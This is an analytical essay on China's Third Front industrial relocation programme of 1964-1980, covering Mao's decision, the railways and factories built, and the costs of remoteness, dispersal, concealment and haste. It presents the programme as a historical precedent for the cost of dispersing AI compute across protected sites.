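# China's Third Front as a Precedent for the Cost of Dispersing Industry and AI Compute

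## The threat of war, the 1964 decision and what was built

The Third Front was a programme under which China built defence plants and heavy industry in its mountainous interior between 1964 and 1980, so that it could keep producing weapons if an American or Soviet attack destroyed the factories near its coast. It took nearly 40 per cent of the national budget for new plant and infrastructure. Owners of AI compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips) that trains and runs AI models, now face a similar choice. A state or company that fears sabotage could spread its data centres over many protected sites instead of a few large ones, but this might slow its research by an amount that is hard to predict. The Third Front is a large historical case of a state spending heavily on this kind of protection.

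### From a consumer plan to a war plan

In early 1964 China's leaders were still repairing the damage of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt from 1958 to industrialise at great speed, which ended in a famine that killed around 30 million people. Deng Xiaoping, Liu Shaoqi and the head of the State Planning Commission, Li Fuchun, had cut investment and reopened rural markets, and were now preparing the Third Five-Year Plan, for 1966 to 1970. The Communist Party's Central Committee (中共中央, 1964) circulated a first draft on 2 May. The plan's first task was to develop agriculture and largely solve the people's problems of food, clothing and daily necessities. The second was a "moderate" strengthening of defence, and the third was to develop basic industry as far as farming and defence required. Agriculture would get 20 per cent of investment and defence industry 9 to 9.5 per cent. The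 planners proposed to complete a small but full set of defence industries in 1972, although the defence-industry office wanted it by 1970. The planners admitted that they were not sure they had the balance right. The economist Barry Naughton (1988), in *The Third Front*, cites a Chinese account that the draft would have put 70 per cent of investment on the coast and 20 per cent inland.

Five days before the planners dated their draft, the War Department of the General Staff (1964) finished a survey of how well the economy would withstand a surprise attack. Fourteen cities of more than a million people held about 60 per cent of the civil machinery industry, 50 per cent of the chemical industry and 52 per cent of the defence industry, including 72.7 per cent of aircraft production and 77.8 per cent of warship production. Most of China's big cities were in coastal areas open to air strikes.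 The main rail junctions, bridges and harbours were close to the cities, and the large reservoirs, 17 of them near important cities, could not release their water quickly in an emergency. The officers asked the State Council, China's cabinet, to set up a committee to find practical countermeasures, but they did not propose a new industrial base in the mountains.

On 27 May 1964 Mao called in Deng and a few others and told them that a country without a military rear was in trouble in an age of atomic bombs, as Covell Meyskens recounts in *The Third Front Campaign*. He wanted a steelworks at Panzhihua, in the far south of Sichuan province, with railways, coal and arms plants around it. Arguing against the draft plan, he compared agriculture and defence to two fists that could hit hard only if the body sat firmly on basic industry, according to Marukawa (1993) in *中国の「三線建設」（I）*. On 8 June Mao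 told the Politburo that every province needed its own military-industrial base, and on 16 June he asked for a militia in every county. He had in mind Chiang Kai-shek's withdrawal into the interior before the Japanese in 1938 and Stalin's loss of the western Soviet Union to the Germans in 1941. Mao believed neither leader had prepared for retreat, writes Lorenz Lüthi (2020) in *Mao's Secret Factories in Cold War China*.

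Mao's colleagues, remembering the Great Leap, recommended only surveys and plans for a few selected projects. In early August, American warships reported attacks by North Vietnamese boats in the Gulf of Tonkin. The United States bombed North Vietnam, and Congress authorised the president to use force in the region. On 12 August Premier Zhou Enlai approved the Panzhihua steelworks, the Liupanshui coal mines in Guizhou, and three railways to connect Sichuan, Guizhou and Yunnan. On the same day Mao (1964) returned the General Staff's survey with a note in which he called it "excellent". A few days later he told a party meeting that factories should divide in two and send one part inland without delay. Schools, the Academy of Sciences and Peking University had to move as well, he said, and if rails ran short, builders could take them up from other lines.

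*Report on How Our Country's Economic Construction Should Prepare Itself* (Li, Bo and Luo, 1964) turned this into policy on 19 August. Its signatories were Li Fuchun, Vice-Premier Bo Yibo and Chief of the General Staff Luo Ruiqing. It ruled out new projects in the exposed zone, above all in the zone's fifteen largest cities. Projects already under way there had to shrink and finish early, unless they could start operating within two years. Existing plants, especially in arms and machinery, had to move inland in whole or in part, as did leading universities and research institutes. New projects anywhere in the country had to be dispersed, close to mountains and concealed.

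In January 1965 Mao transferred control of the Third Five-Year Plan to a small committee under the oil minister, Yu Qiuli, that excluded Liu, Deng and Li Fuchun. According to Marukawa, by September 1965 it was in substance a plan for war preparation. It aimed to place about half of the country's arms-making capacity, apart from shipbuilding, in the interior by 1970.

### What the leaders feared, and how far they agreed

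In 1964 China's main enemy was the United States, which had bases from South Korea to the Philippines, a growing force in Vietnam and thousands of nuclear weapons. China did not test its first bomb until that October. American hints of a limited strike on the Chinese bomb programme had already led to a smaller forerunner of the Third Front. In November 1963 the ministry in charge of nuclear weapons planned a second set of plants in the south-west, in case it lost the first.

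The Soviet Union, China's ally in the 1950s, had by then become a second threat, with about 200,000 troops on the northern border. When Chinese and Soviet soldiers fought there in 1969, China's leaders began to expect an invasion or nuclear strikes. Lüthi thinks Soviet psychological pressure and China's isolation explain much of the scare.

Historians disagree about how far fear of war explains the decision. Naughton wrote in 1988 that the programme answered a perceived external threat with "the broad support of China's national leaders", and several later historians followed him. Meyskens's *Mao's Third Front* (2020), which draws on party documents that Naughton lacked, finds that Deng, Liu and Li Fuchun gave the idea only partial support from May to August 1964 and kept pressing for their coastal and consumer plan. In this account, Mao used foreign tension to wear down their resistance,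 and they gave way only after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. Marukawa goes further and treats the war threat as a supporting argument. Mao had been unhappy since 1962 with the decision to continue the retrenchment until 1965, so on this view he would have rejected the draft plan even in a calmer year. Marukawa also notes that in June 1965 Mao sent back a revised plan as too large and told officials not to overburden the people. Mao would hardly have slowed the work if he had expected war within months. The programme also started with ore mines and railway tunnels, which took too long to build for an emergency.

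These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence for resistance comes from the summer of 1964 and the evidence for unity mostly from later. In May 1965, for instance, Liu told military planners that the Third Front had to go ahead, since quick preparation might delay a war or even deter an invader (*Speech at the Reception of the Comrades of the Central Military Commission*, Liu 1965). But Mao had called Liu a revisionist, a grave charge in the party, four months earlier, so the speech is weak evidence of what Liu would have chosen freely. Meyskens's account of how the decision came about is therefore more convincing, though Mao's fear may still have been genuine, as Lüthi believes it was. The size of the programme is a poor guide to what China's leaders thought protection was worth, because some of the spending served Mao's wish for faster heavy industry and his contest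 with his colleagues.

### Three fronts and two programmes

Mao divided the country into three fronts by exposure to attack. The First Front was the coast and the exposed border regions, the Second Front was the belt behind it, and the Third Front was the deep interior. Marukawa's working definition of the Third Front covers all or most of Sichuan, Guizhou, Yunnan, Shaanxi, Gansu, Qinghai and Ningxia, and the western parts of Shanxi, Henan, Hubei and Hunan. The term had an earlier and narrower use. In January 1962 Lin Biao, the defence minister, had imagined the Nationalists attacking Shanghai from Taiwan, with Chinese forces falling back to a second line near Suzhou and a third in the hills of Anhui.

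The word "front" then came to cover two building programmes. Central ministries planned and ran the Big Third Front in the deep interior. They meant it to hold every stage of production from ore to missile, so that it could supply a long war alone if the First and Second Fronts fell. Provinces nearer the coast built the Small Third Front, a set of rear bases in their own hills, mainly to make light arms and ammunition for fighting close by. Provincial work followed the landing of US Marines in Vietnam in March 1965 (Lüthi, 2008, *The Vietnam War and China's Third-Line Defense Planning before the Cultural Revolution*). The first plan listed more than 700 projects for completion by 1967, a target the provinces missed by about 30 per cent. By 1980 the Small Third Front had 268 conventional-weapons plants with 280,000 employees.

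Shanghai's rear base shows how the purpose of such a plan could change. The city first meant to build branches of twelve research institutes in southern Anhui, so that its scientific expertise would survive if bombs destroyed the city. After radicals took over the municipal government in 1967, the base turned mainly to arms production, and by 1977 it had grown to 83 factories and other units across 16 counties and towns. In *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years*, Naughton (2024) counts 16 machinery factories that moved from Shandong's coastal cities into the province's hills and six larger ones that left for the Big Third Front.

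### Two waves of construction and a slow end

The first wave ran from 1964 to 1966 and concentrated on the south-west, the region that seemed safest from an American attack. In September 1964 Li Fuchun announced that a conventional-weapons base around Chongqing would take about three years, a steel and arms base at Jiuquan in Gansu five to six, and Panzhihua seven to eight. To avoid the disorder of the Great Leap, the leadership gave central planners sole authority and barred local officials from starting projects themselves. But according to Marukawa, the central ministries chose their sites separately, without a settled overall design, and used the campaign to revive projects that they had started or planned during the Great Leap and then dropped. These included Panzhihua, Jiuquan, the Chengdu–Kunming railway and the heavy machinery works at Deyang in Sichuan. Two of the railways, from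 Sichuan to Guizhou and from Guizhou to Yunnan, were already in the consumer-centred draft of April 1964. China would probably have built some of the Third Front anyway, later or on a smaller scale, and any estimate of its cost has to allow for that.

In late 1966 the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party, disrupted the work. Red Guards seized Peng Dehuai, the former defence minister who was deputy head of the south-western construction committee, and took him to Beijing. The committee collapsed soon after. Factions fought at building sites, and material supplies broke down. China as a whole completed only 64.5 per cent of its planned capital construction in 1967, and about 61 per cent of a rough target in 1968.

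The border clashes of 1969 set off the second wave of construction, which lasted until 1971. Builders continued the south-western projects and began hundreds of others in central and north-western China. Panzhihua began producing iron in 1970, and the Chengdu–Kunming railway, about 1,100 kilometres long, opened the same year.

Two events then removed much of the pressure. Lin Biao, by now Mao's designated successor and a leading advocate of war preparation, died in a plane crash in September 1971 as he fled the country. In February 1972 Richard Nixon visited Beijing, and the prospect of war with the United States receded. Hardly any new Third Front projects began after 1971, but completing the unfinished ones still took about a third of the national construction budget until the late 1970s, when Deng and his allies turned investment back towards the coast. State funding for the programme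 ended around 1979–80. Sources therefore give different end dates. Naughton's 1988 article uses 1971, when the last wave of new projects ended, and Meyskens uses 1980, when state funding stopped. The secrecy lasted nearly as long, and the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, first printed the words "Third Front construction" in January 1978.

### Workers, projects and factories

About 15 million people worked on the Third Front. Kendall and Meyskens (2024), in *Afterlives of the Third Front*, estimate that four million came from cities and 11 million from the countryside, most of the latter as temporary builders. Meyskens's essay on the campaign puts the urban group at about one million. China used labour in place of machinery it did not have, as Meyskens (2020) shows for the railways in *Third Front Railroads*. Workers hauled supplies on shoulder poles and often installed heavy equipment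 by hand. A villager on a construction site earned about 32 yuan a month and kept about six after the home village took its share. That was still attractive where a year's farm work brought 11 to 15 yuan.

Much of what China built in the Third Front did not produce weapons. Marukawa breaks down state investment in the eleven Third Front provinces from 1965 to 1975. The shares are approximate because the totals include some local projects unrelated to war preparation.

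| Kind of project | Share of investment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, other transport and communications | about 20% | Chengdu–Kunming, Sichuan–Guizhou and Guizhou–Kunming railways |
| Steel, other metals, chemicals and building materials | at least 20% | Panzhihua and Jiuquan steelworks |
| Energy | 17% | Liupanshui coal mines, Liujiaxia dam in Gansu |
| Defence industry and military research | 16% | Weapons plants around Chongqing, aircraft plants in Guizhou |
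| Civil machinery | 6% | Power-equipment works at Deyang |

Defence plants took less than a fifth because the interior had few railways, power stations or steelworks to support them. Before the state could make tanks or aircraft there, it had to build most of the industries that supply tank and aircraft factories.

The Third Front was mainly new construction, although people often describe it as a relocation. Between 1964 and early 1971 the ministries carried out about 380 relocations, moving some 140,000 employees and 38,000 machines inland. Shanghai alone sent 92,000 workers between 1964 and 1973. In many cases only a workshop or a section of a research institute moved, and the parent plant stayed. Over the whole programme the state created more than 2,000 large and medium-sized enterprises and research institutes, 45 production and research bases and some 30 new industrial towns. There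 was thus fewer than one relocation for every five enterprises or institutes, and the 140,000 people who moved with their workplaces were a small fraction of the city workers who went inland.

New plants still drew on old ones. The Second Automobile Works, in the mountains of Hubei, counts as new construction, but its skilled workers and much of its equipment came from existing industry. The best workers at the First Automobile Works in Changchun, the Soviet-built factory that was then China's only real car and lorry plant, competed for places there, and the new plant also received some of the country's most advanced machinery.

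## Remote, scattered and hidden: three site rules and what each one cost

In August 1964 Li and colleagues proposed a rule of dispersal, closeness to mountains and concealment, which also circulated in narrower versions. That month the State Construction Commission told a meeting on relocation that Third Front projects should be widely dispersed but locally clustered, and that only a few advanced defence projects had to be near mountains, scattered and hidden. The commission did not define these projects, as Hu Yuehan notes in *三线建设初期的工厂筹建*, a study of how one electronics-equipment plant came to be built. Ministries, provinces and plant directors could therefore each read the rule in their own way. Fan and Zou (2017), in *Industrialization from Scratch*, quote the best-known version as "dispersed, hidden, close to the mountains, and when necessary, in caves".

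The rule was strictest in 1970, when Lin Biao's influence was greatest. According to Marukawa (1993), in *中国の「三線建設」（II）*, the draft Fourth Five-Year Plan (1971–1975) extended the previous plan's rule for arms plants to all industry. The most important factories had to put their key equipment in caves. The government never formally adopted the draft, but investment in 1970 and 1971 followed it.

The slogan combines three decisions that a planner could take separately. Remoteness puts a plant far from cities, suppliers and transport. Dispersal splits what could be one site into many, and concealment hides a site from observation. "Close to mountains" combines concealment with remoteness, because a valley that hides a factory from the air in western China is usually also far from anything the factory needs. Marukawa points out that the army could have used the uplands near Taiyuan and Wuhan,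 in the Second Front, which were close to existing steelworks and railways. Arms plants there could have started work much sooner. Some Third Front plants were not remote. Naughton mentions two factories at Luzhou in Sichuan that stood on the edge of a city. An owner of data centres could likewise disperse them among well-connected places, so it matters which decision produced which cost.

### Remoteness: building everything the plant needs

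A factory in an established city can connect to existing power lines, water mains and railways, hire people who already have homes, and buy parts from nearby firms. In the Third Front, where only about 7 per cent of the population was urban in 1964, the state had to provide most of this itself. Using China's 1985 industrial census, Fan and Zou found that the region held 13 per cent of the large and medium-sized factories founded before 1964, but 32 per cent of those founded between 1964 and 1978. The newer factories stood in less urban and more thinly populated counties, farther from provincial capitals.

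Planners often skimped on workers' needs. Marukawa lists the neglect of housing and public facilities among five main causes of waste, because it left many workers discontented and difficult to manage. At Factory 4504 in Hubei, which Hu studied, nearly 1,400 workers and relatives had no winter supplies in October 1970, and the managers had to ask the local defence-industry office for cotton, stoves and charcoal. The plant's clinic, which had 15 doctors and one operating table, also treated local farmers, who had almost no other medical care, and the plant asked its ministry for 40 more beds. A factory in a city would have relied on the city for most of these supplies and services.

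Panzhihua, the steel complex in southern Sichuan, was remote, but its designers kept the main works together on one site and so avoided most of the costs of dispersal. Planners chose the place for its large deposit of iron ore. A steelworks uses well over a tonne of ore for each tonne of iron it makes, so building beside the mine saves a great deal of freight. But machinery, food and most of the workforce had to come from far away, and the steel had to travel to its users. The works also needed coal from elsewhere, so the steelworks, the Liupanshui mines and the new railways would have been of little use without one another. Li Fuchun's timetable gave Panzhihua more than twice as long as the arms base around Chongqing, which was already an industrial city. Remoteness accounts for only part of that gap, because steelworks take longer to build than arms plants anywhere.

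Railways were the largest item in the cost of remoteness. Builders laid more than 8,000 kilometres of track in western China during the programme, 55 per cent of all the railway China built between 1965 and 1980, according to *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China* (Meyskens, 2015). How hard each line was to build depended on the terrain. On the 753-kilometre line from Jiaozuo to Zhicheng, in central China, bridges and tunnels make up 7 per cent of the length, and workers finished it in 1970 and 1971. On the 1,100-kilometre Chengdu–Kunming railway, 991 bridges and 427 tunnels make up 40 per cent of the length. Building it took about 360,000 soldiers of the army's Railway Corps, 341,000 rural militia members and 34,000 railway office staff. After construction restarted in 1964, it took another six years.

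Building this line killed 2,100 workers, or nearly two per kilometre. Naughton adds that builders had to redo many sections to correct design errors and that the line carried few passengers in the 1980s and 1990s. When engineers later built a modern line between the two cities, they abandoned about a quarter of the original route.

Remoteness caused some of the deaths, because tunnelling through mountains with hand tools would have killed people at any pace, but the campaign style of construction probably added to them. Haste caused the design errors. The abandoned quarter of the track is not strong evidence of waste, because it had carried traffic for decades before better tunnelling made a different route possible.

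### Dispersal: one factory in many valleys

The Second Automobile Works, now the Dongfeng company, is the best-documented case of planners splitting a single factory into pieces. Mao ordered it in late 1952, and the search for a site took 14 years, according to CarNewsChina's *The Big Read* (2022). The first choice was Wuchang, a district of Wuhan, which had other industry and good connections. The machinery ministry rejected it because several factories close together on an open plain would have been easy to bomb. In 1955 the planners chose an empty field outside Chengdu, but they shelved the project a year later, when builders were in short supply and officials disagreed about the factory's size. A plan for Hunan province lapsed in 1960 for lack of money.

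In 1964 Mao revived the project and asked for a site near a major railway. The ministry chose a place in Hunan on the planned line from Sichuan to Wuhan and sent its proposal to the central government in October. The government then rerouted the line through Hubei, and the planners had to start again. In October 1966 they settled on Shiyan, a village of a few hundred people in the Hubei mountains. Time's *False Alarm* counts 80 deep valleys in the area and puts the nearest transport hub, Wuhan, four hours away by train. The Cultural Revolution and another review of the site delayed the main construction until 1969. The ministry gave up Wuhan for defence reasons, but much of the delay came from money, politics and the rerouted railway.

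To protect the works from air attack, the central government placed its 23 sub-factories in eight to ten valleys, over a distance of roughly 10 to 22 kilometres. Mountain roads, bridges and railway lines connected them (Luo and Zhu, 2018, *Local Adjustment with Path-dependence*). Because Chinese planners of the time put housing beside the workplace, the town grew as eight clusters, three to five kilometres apart, each with its own schools, hospital, warehouses and freight yard.

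This layout raised costs in two ways. The first was transport. Factories had to bring parts from different valleys together for final assembly, which took more lorries and loading. They also had to keep larger stocks, because a blocked road in one valley could stop work in the others.

The second cost was the loss of economies of scale. Engineers often assume that the cost of a boiler house or similar installation rises with about the 0.6 power of its capacity, so doubling the capacity raises the cost by only about half. On that assumption, eight equal installations cost 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as much as a single one with the same total capacity. The rule is rough and can't show what Shiyan actually paid. It also fits power and heating better than schools, because eight small schools cost only a little more than one large school with the same number of pupils. Most of the duplication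 is paid for once, at the start, while moving parts between valleys costs money for as long as the factory runs.

Luo and Zhu judge Shiyan's scattered layout uneconomic but think the town still developed smoothly because the central government supported it generously. Between 1973 and 1982 the finance ministry spent 47.1 million yuan on Shiyan's basic urban infrastructure. Any new town in the mountains would have needed much of that infrastructure, so only part of the sum is a cost of dispersal.

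Remoteness made the early years harder still. Hu cites the memoir of an official who recruited workers for the factory, which describes them fetching water by handcart from far away. Each had half a cup in the morning for brushing teeth and another half to wet a towel. While the site was under construction, engineers from older car plants assembled the first lorries by hand in a wooden shed. The first assembly line opened in the summer of 1971, and a second, with a capacity of 5,000 civilian lorries a year, followed in 1978.

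Duplication between regions had a different cause, the demand for self-sufficiency. The 1970 draft plan divided the country into ten zones, and each was supposed to have its own steel, arms, machinery, energy and chemical industries so that it could keep fighting if the enemy cut it off. Marukawa finds that planners paid little attention to the division of labour between projects, which led to unnecessary freight and to bases that each tried to make everything. Dispersed, specialised plants that traded with one another would have needed less investment, although an enemy could have stopped several by destroying one.

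### Concealment: Factory 4504 and its hillside

Factory 4504, under the ministry that ran China's electronics industry, made specialised equipment for producing radio components. A parent plant in Shaanxi supplied its managers and more than 400 technical staff and workers. Hu used the site committee's minutes from 1969 to 1971 and interviews to reconstruct how its leaders chose the site and built on it.

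The army representatives and political officers wanted the whole plant in the hills, where bombers would have trouble finding it. The engineers and production managers accepted wide dispersal but wanted to be near road junctions and market towns. At a meeting with the provincial military command, the plant's head of construction said that an ordinary factory of this kind should be a little nearer a railway or road. The chief of staff replied that railways and roads were military targets and accused the construction head of having no sense of war readiness. The construction head had to make a formal self-criticism.

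A former head of the foundry described three sites that the team turned down. Yichang was hilly and had no railway to bring in the iron, coal and large amounts of sand that a foundry needs. A plain further north was suitable except for a large electricity substation nearby, which the team expected an enemy to bomb. The third site had a cave, open ground in front and hills behind, but it was below a reservoir, and a hit on the dam would have flooded the factory. The substation and the reservoir would have made those sites cheaper to run, but they also made them targets. The team chose a hillside 15 kilometres south-east of the town of Nanzhang.

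Hu notes that building on the slope added labour. The factory was there both to hide and because Third Front factories were forbidden to take farmland. The managers moved the forging workshop to another slope because the road to its first site would have crossed rice fields, and they put all the housing uphill. This saved a little over half a hectare of paddy. But the builders cut into the hill to make level ground and tipped the earth into a pond that farmers had used for irrigation, which caused a new problem. Even in a country with no fear of attack, a factory that could not use flat farmland would have faced some of these difficulties.

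The committee also argued about canteens. Some members wanted several scattered over the hillside in case of an air raid, while others wanted only one, to save money and staff. In July 1970 the committee agreed on two. This was a small cost of dispersal, but similar decisions recurred across the plant, and arguments from war readiness were hard to oppose.

Other plants had more freedom. At the Hongquan factory in Sichuan, the director, the party secretary and the chief engineer gave up a site of gullies and cliffs for flatter ground nearby. Planners at Tianshui in Gansu studied their sites repeatedly and did not insist on caves or complete concealment. Hu explains that the second wave drew on lessons from the first and left local leaders some room to adapt the rule. Factory 4504 was also part of the second wave, so its experience shows how the rule worked under a strict provincial command,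 not how it worked everywhere.

The wish to protect plants also affected where railways ran. Meyskens found that project managers often kept main lines at a distance from the factories they served, including Panzhihua and Shiyan, and then had to build extra roads and branch lines. Naughton writes that some projects went underground, a more extreme way of hiding a plant. Workers must dig out every square metre of a cave workshop, and its machines need drainage, ventilation and dry air for as long as they run, whether or not a war comes.

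### Haste, politics and secrecy

Much of the waste in the Third Front came from the speed of the work. During the second wave, from 1969, the leadership promoted a policy called the "Three Simultaneities", under which builders surveyed, designed and built at the same time instead of in sequence. According to Meyskens, technicians usually objected that they needed more time because machines and materials had not arrived. Their managers, often army officers, accused them of "slavish comprador philosophy", meaning that they trusted foreign-style machinery more than the masses, and then set a deadline even earlier than the government's. Workers put up structures before anyone knew whether the ground would hold them. The railway from Xiangfan to Chongqing opened in 1973 but needed repairs and was not properly usable until 1979.

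The steelworks at Wuyang in Henan is the clearest example of money wasted through haste. Planners wanted it to cover every step from ore to rolled steel. Four years after construction began, they discovered that the local ore contained uranium and was useless for making iron. They stopped work on the mine, the furnaces and the steel plant and kept only the rolling mill. Marukawa, citing Naughton's earlier research, reports that the project had consumed 700 million yuan, several hundred million of it wasted. A proper survey would have prevented the loss, and a steelworks in an industrial center would also have failed if it had relied on the same ore. Panzhihua was farther from China's cities than Wuyang, but its ore was usable.

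Factory 4504 was also rushed. Early in 1970, when the plant had neither workshops nor proper materials, its leaders decided to build its first machine tool as a political gift for the May holidays. Foundry workers broke up rock by hand to make casting sand. The plant had no power hammer, and the wait to use a neighbouring factory's was more than ten days, so staff, soldiers and farmers forged a main part with sledgehammers through the night. They finished the machine a week early. The ministry then asked for 200 machines in 1971. The production team had no milling machines and too few trained workers, and some of its members wanted to offer 100 or 150 instead.

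The pace and confusion of construction also led to losses. A stocktaking campaign at the factory found that 90 tonnes of cement, 34 tonnes of steel and 75 cubic metres of timber had disappeared without anyone asking about them. These losses were a matter of management, since they could have occurred at an open site and were not inevitable at a hidden one.

Marukawa's other causes of waste support the same conclusion. In some plants, one badly designed section held back all the rest, and many plants had no clear product and so received no orders when they were finished. Almost any project could go ahead if its sponsors called it a defence project, so ministries, provinces and army commands started as many as they could. In the aircraft industry, officials often began building before they had studied the plans properly, and the government later stopped or postponed 28 projects.

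Secrecy, unlike concealment, hides information rather than buildings. Workers were not supposed to tell relatives where their factory was and used a post office box for letters. For *Ordinary Life Within an Extraordinary Project*, Kendall (2025) interviewed retired workers from an electronics base in Guizhou, some of whom thought these rules were superficial. One recalled that a report about the base had appeared in Japan while his factory was still under construction. Secrecy can raise costs by keeping outside specialists from seeing a project and correcting its mistakes. At Factory 4504 and on the railways, however, the specialists were already there, and their superiors overruled them. Politics caused the loss of expertise in these cases, and a concentrated factory run by the same army officers would have suffered it too.

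The table assigns the main costs in these cases to their causes. Where two causes are hard to separate, it names both.

| Documented cost | Main cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 991 bridges and 427 tunnels on the Chengdu–Kunming railway | Remoteness | Planners had wanted the line before 1964 |
| 2,100 deaths on the same railway | Remoteness and haste | Shortage of machinery |
| Rebuilding of its faulty sections | Haste | Difficult ground |
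| Later abandonment of about a quarter of its route | Remoteness, through the terrain | Better tunnelling methods in later decades |
| Housing, clinics and winter supplies at mountain plants | Remoteness | Planners' neglect of workers' needs |
| Roads, bridges and railway lines between the 23 sub-factories at Shiyan | Dispersal | Mountain terrain |
| Schools, hospitals and warehouses in eight clusters at Shiyan | Dispersal | The custom of housing workers beside the factory |
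| Two canteens at Factory 4504 | Dispersal | Political pressure |
| Extra branch lines and roads to plants away from main railways | Concealment and protection | None recorded |
| Cutting into the hillside at Factory 4504 | Concealment | The ban on using farmland |
| A full set of industries in every zone | Self-sufficiency | Rivalry between ministries and provinces |
| Several hundred million yuan lost at Wuyang | Haste | None recorded |
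| Six years of repairs on the Xiangfan–Chongqing railway | Haste | Mountain terrain |
| Missing cement, steel and timber at Factory 4504 | Poor management | Haste |

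## Money, idle capacity and moving out again: the costs on record

The costs given for Shiyan, Factory 4504 and the Chengdu–Kunming railway each cover a single project. The main record for the whole programme is capital construction investment, the Chinese planning category for state spending on new plant and infrastructure. The total cited in English-language sources is too small by a factor of ten.

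### What China spent

Meyskens puts the cost of the Third Front at 20.5 billion yuan and says it exceeded that of the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap Forward combined. The figure is too low for that comparison to hold, since both campaigns lasted years and China spent 20.9 billion yuan on capital construction in 1966 alone, according to Marukawa. The journalist Yang Jisheng (2016) gives 205.268 billion yuan for 1965 to 1980 in *文革期間的國民經濟*, a study of the economy during the Cultural Revolution, citing the Chinese historian Chen Donglin. *Chongqing Daily* (2024) gives the same total, rounded, and counts more than 1,100 large and medium-sized projects.

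The figure of 20.5 billion yuan probably comes from a unit error. Chinese statistics express large sums in *yi*, and one *yi* is 100 million. The programme cost 2,052 *yi*, or 205.2 billion yuan, but misreading a *yi* as ten million gives 20.5 billion. Provincial accounts support the larger number. Dai Honggang (2010) reports that Gansu province alone received 5.3 billion yuan up to 1970 and 10.25 billion in the following decade. That would be three-quarters of a national total of 20.5 billion, yet Sichuan received more than any other province. The larger total, 205 billion yuan, was more than two and a half times the Chinese state's revenue in 1976.

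The region's share of national investment changed a good deal over the period. The table combines Yang's figures with Marukawa's. The single-year shares leave out spending that the statistics do not assign to any province.

| Period | Third Front region's share of capital construction investment |
|---|---|
| 1963 | 32.6% |
| 1965 | 46.5% |
| 1966 | 54.0% |
| 1966–70 (Third Five-Year Plan) | 49.4% |
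| 1973 | 43.1% |
| 1965–75 | 43.5% |
| 1965–80 | 39.0% |

Subtracting the 1965–75 totals from the 1965–80 totals gives the region a share of about a third for 1976–80. This is approximate, because Marukawa counts eleven provinces and the longer series probably counts thirteen, but it suggests that the region's share was back near its 1963 level by the late 1970s.

Only part of the 205 billion yuan was therefore the cost of protection, because the region would have received a lot of money anyway. At its 1963 share of investment, it would have received about 170 billion over the same years, which would mean the programme added only about 35 billion. The planners' abandoned 1964 draft supposedly gave the interior just 20 per cent, and on that basis the programme added about 100 billion. Both calculations assume that total investment would have been the same without the Third Front, but it might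 well have been smaller.

Investment figures leave out some of the spending on war preparation. Yang describes how defence-industry offices at every level of government ordered civilian factories to make weapons, whatever the cost. This spending did not appear in the defence budget, and he thinks nobody can now add it up. Households paid for much of the effort. From 1970 to 1975 China put between 31 and 34 per cent of its national income into investment and inventories, which was very high for so poor a country. The average wage in state enterprises fell from 652 yuan in 1965 to 605 in 1976, while official prices hardly moved.

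### Money that did not become working plant

Chinese statisticians record how much of each year's construction spending becomes usable fixed assets. The rest goes to unfinished buildings, abandoned projects and costs that produce no asset. Yang reports that 46.7 per cent of Third Front spending became usable assets in 1966–70. The national rate during the Great Leap, which Chinese planners remembered for its waste, was 62.2 per cent.

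From 1965 to 1980, state investment in the region produced 114.5 billion yuan of assets, or 56 per cent of the amount spent. Yang's national totals imply a rate of about 71 per cent for the rest of China. At that rate, the Third Front would have gained about 30 billion yuan more in plant, railways and mines. Some of the gap arose because the region had more than its share of tunnels, dams and mines, and money spent on a tunnel does not count as an asset until the line opens. However, most of the big railways were open by 1980.

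The comparison also helps to separate the effects of the Third Front from those of the political disorder of those years. Marukawa gives a national rate of 59.5 per cent for 1966–70. If the Third Front took about half the money and converted 47 per cent of it, the rest of the country must have converted around 72 per cent, in the same years and under the same planning system. The disorder hit south-western building sites hard, so it can explain part of the difference, but only if it did far more damage there than elsewhere.

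Spending regularly exceeded the annual plan. The 1966 national budget for capital construction was 15.6 billion yuan. The government raised it to 17.2 billion during the year, largely for the Third Front, but spent 18.8 billion. In 1970 ministries and provinces obtained about five billion yuan more than planned, an excess of about a fifth, mostly for arms plants and Third Front projects. State employers were supposed to hire 3.06 million people in 1970 and 1971 but hired 9.83 million, more than six million of them from villages. Marukawa notes that the loss of farm workers tightened the food supply. These are national totals. Budgets and final costs for individual projects are much harder to find, so nobody can say how far a typical Third Front factory exceeded its estimate.

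The steelworks at Jiuquan and Shuicheng are good examples of delays. Li Fuchun set a timetable of five to six years for Jiuquan. About twenty years later, in 1985, the works produced 620,000 tons of pig iron and only 5,900 tons of steel, according to the notes to Naughton's 1988 article. Shuicheng, in Guizhou, produced 500,000 tons of iron and 35,000 tons of steel. An integrated steelworks normally turns most of its iron into steel on site, so both plants had apparently run for years with their steelmaking missing or barely working.

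After 1971 planners stretched out construction schedules, and from 1973 they withdrew workers from the sites and cancelled planned projects that had not started. In 1979 the government cut industrial investment sharply and declared many of the remaining Third Front projects complete. Some of these had serious trouble starting production, so a count of "completed" projects overstates what the programme achieved.

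In 1982 Naughton, then a foreign researcher at Wuhan University, came across a Chinese economist's remark that "we wasted 100 billion yuan on the Third Front". People often repeat this number, but Naughton reports no calculation behind it. It is close to the 91 billion yuan of spending that had not become usable assets by 1980, which may be what the economist meant. If so, "wasted" was too strong, because every construction programme has some such spending, and elsewhere in China the share was 29 per cent.

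### Factories with little to do

The Third Front's military plants used very little of their capacity, and the available figures agree fairly well. Capacity utilisation, meaning actual output or use as a share of what the installed equipment could deliver, was 16 per cent at an electronics base in Guizhou in 1983. A sample survey in August 1987 found around 30 per cent for military plants in the region, and less for precision and advanced equipment. In a later essay, *「三線建設」と中国西部地域の現在*, Marukawa gives a range of 20 to 30 per cent. Civilian machinery plants did better, using about 60 per cent of their capacity. Marukawa estimates that equipment worth more than 20 billion yuan stood idle across the region.

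An arms factory built for a long war is supposed to have spare capacity in peacetime, so an idle shell plant is not a failure in the way an idle textile mill is. Orders also fell after 1979, when the government cut the share of spending that went to defence, so a factory that was busy in 1970 could be nearly empty in 1983 with the same location and equipment. The need for spare wartime capacity does not explain idle civilian machinery plants, which had no such reserve to keep, or plants that could not have run at full capacity even in a war. Some plants had no solution for water, power or transport when they were due to open. At the Hailin bearing factory, 80 kilometres from the city of Tianshui in Gansu, the local water turned out to be contaminated, so lorries had to bring in drinking water. Landslides and floods destroyed some factories, and damp in the caves ruined machines. Naughton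 writes that many plants produced nothing at all and that others assembled tiny batches by hand.

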